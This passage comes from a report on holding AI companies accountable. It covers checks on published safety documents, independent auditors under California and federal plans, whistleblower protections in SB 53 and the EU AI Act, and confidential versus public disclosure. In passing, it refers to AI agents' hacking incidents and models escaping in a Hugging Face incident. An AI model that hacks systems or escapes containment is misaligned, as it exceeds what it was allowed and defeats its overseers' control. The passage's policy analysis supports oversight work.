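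Checking documents can also put candid companies at a disadvantage. If OpenAI had left its admission about weak monitoring out of the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case. SB 53's ban on false statements about compliance helps only if somebody discovers a false one.

Legal powers do not guarantee an answer either. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The state says OpenAI replied to its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the state's account is correct, some of what investigators received was material any watchdog could have downloaded.

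### Independent auditors

An auditor with access to internal records could check whether the safety review in the example took place. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way of dividing this work. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims.

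So far California has done much more to require disclosure than to verify it, since SB 53 requires no audits. The Carnegie team wants the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. The team also says California still has to decide how detailed safety frameworks should be. That decision matters a great deal to watchdogs, because a framework without details gives them nothing to check.

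The federal government is relying on voluntary audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. In January, a watchdog could ask each company who its auditor is, which records the auditor may see and whether the company will publish the results.

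On 18 November, the Governor of California released recommendations for a compulsory system. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them write their own, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. Companies would gain less from writing vague frameworks, because they would have to meet the state's standards whatever they had promised.

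Most of this would need new legislation, though Newsom has already signed two narrower bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A lay group could check whether a company's auditor is on the register, but not whether the auditor did good work.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace one that is too critical. To reduce this problem, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal system in which the government would accredit and supervise private verifiers and, in the final phase, assign one to each area of risk. A related safeguard requires the Commission to consider whether the outside experts it appoints to test models have had contracts with any model provider during at least the previous 12 months.

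Such rules could exclude many of the best-qualified people, because experts often move between companies, research groups and government. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. An auditor with a similar career would face fair questions about independence, although these moves don't show that the report is biased.

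Auditing also helps a lay reader only if the auditor's conclusions become public, as they will in Illinois from 2028. If they stay private, the audit may still improve the company's conduct, but a watchdog would have to take the company's word for what the auditor found.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about problems their company has not shown an auditor. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but the San Francisco Public Press found the protection much narrower than in comparable industries. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, do not qualify. In aviation, rail and car manufacturing, federal law protects any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

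SB 53 protects covered employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law itself. The same article leaves this out when it describes SB 53 as protecting reports only after somebody has been hurt, or when an employee correctly predicts a catastrophe. The newspaper's own comparison table does list violations of the law. A company that ignores its published framework violates SB 53, so a safety employee could report it before anyone was harmed. A general Californian law gives other employees some protection when they report illegal conduct to a government agency.

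Two other gaps in SB 53 could leave an employee who contacts a watchdog unprotected. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to campaigners or journalists. It also has no provision on clawing back shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. A watchdog should therefore suggest that an insider see a lawyer before sending it anything.

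People who supported the original bill disagree about the narrowing. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove in advance how much damage a risk would cause. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that if too many people qualified, some would use the protection unfairly against companies. He also took the companies' fear of losing trade secrets seriously. That fear is a reason to limit where insiders can send documents, but a weak reason to exclude contractors, who could report to the attorney general without revealing anything to a competitor.

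The EU's whistleblower tool accepts reports from contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions. The tool opened in November 2025, but full legal protection followed only on 2 August 2026, the date given in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). A data labeller who works for a contractor might have no protection under SB 53 but could report a false training data summary to the Commission.

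### Who should see the details

Most of these remedies would give the best evidence to officials and auditors, and some people think it should go to them. Under ARI's plan, companies would still publish safety frameworks, but the government would receive confidential filings and publish an annual aggregate report. Companies would also have to file quarterly updates on how far they had automated their own AI research.

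One argument for this approach is that a regulator can hire people with the skill to rerun a test, while most readers of a system card can only note the score. Publishing some details would also help attackers or rivals, and a company may be more frank when plaintiffs aren't reading. The California case partly supports this, since the attorney general obtained a count of incidents far higher than anything in OpenAI's public accounts. But OpenAI allegedly refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knew about, so it was apparently not fully frank even in private. The public knows about the 80 incidents because the state put the number in a public court document.

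The case for public documents is that somebody has to check the regulators too. If the AI Office receives a full report on a model and takes no action, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing wrong or never read the report. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, state auditors found many potential problems that city officials had missed in the same bias audits.

A dispute over the Hugging Face incident shows how little outsiders can establish when notices are private. Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of the incident from a blog post. But Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before their incidents became public, according to a report on the website of Euronext, a stock exchange operator. Publishing the date of OpenAI's notice would settle the dispute without revealing anything about how the models escaped.

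Officials could resolve much of the wider dispute in the same way, by keeping attack methods and trade secrets confidential while publishing which companies they asked for information, when each one replied and why they closed a case. At present, the Commission has to hear a complainant before closing proceedings only if a downstream provider's complaint started them. In August, it did not name the developers that had failed to publish training data summaries.

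Companies could fairly object to being named before they have had a chance to respond. The Commission could meet that objection by naming a company only after it has replied to the preliminary findings. The Commission would hardly need to wait if the fault is a missing document, since anyone can check whether the document exists.
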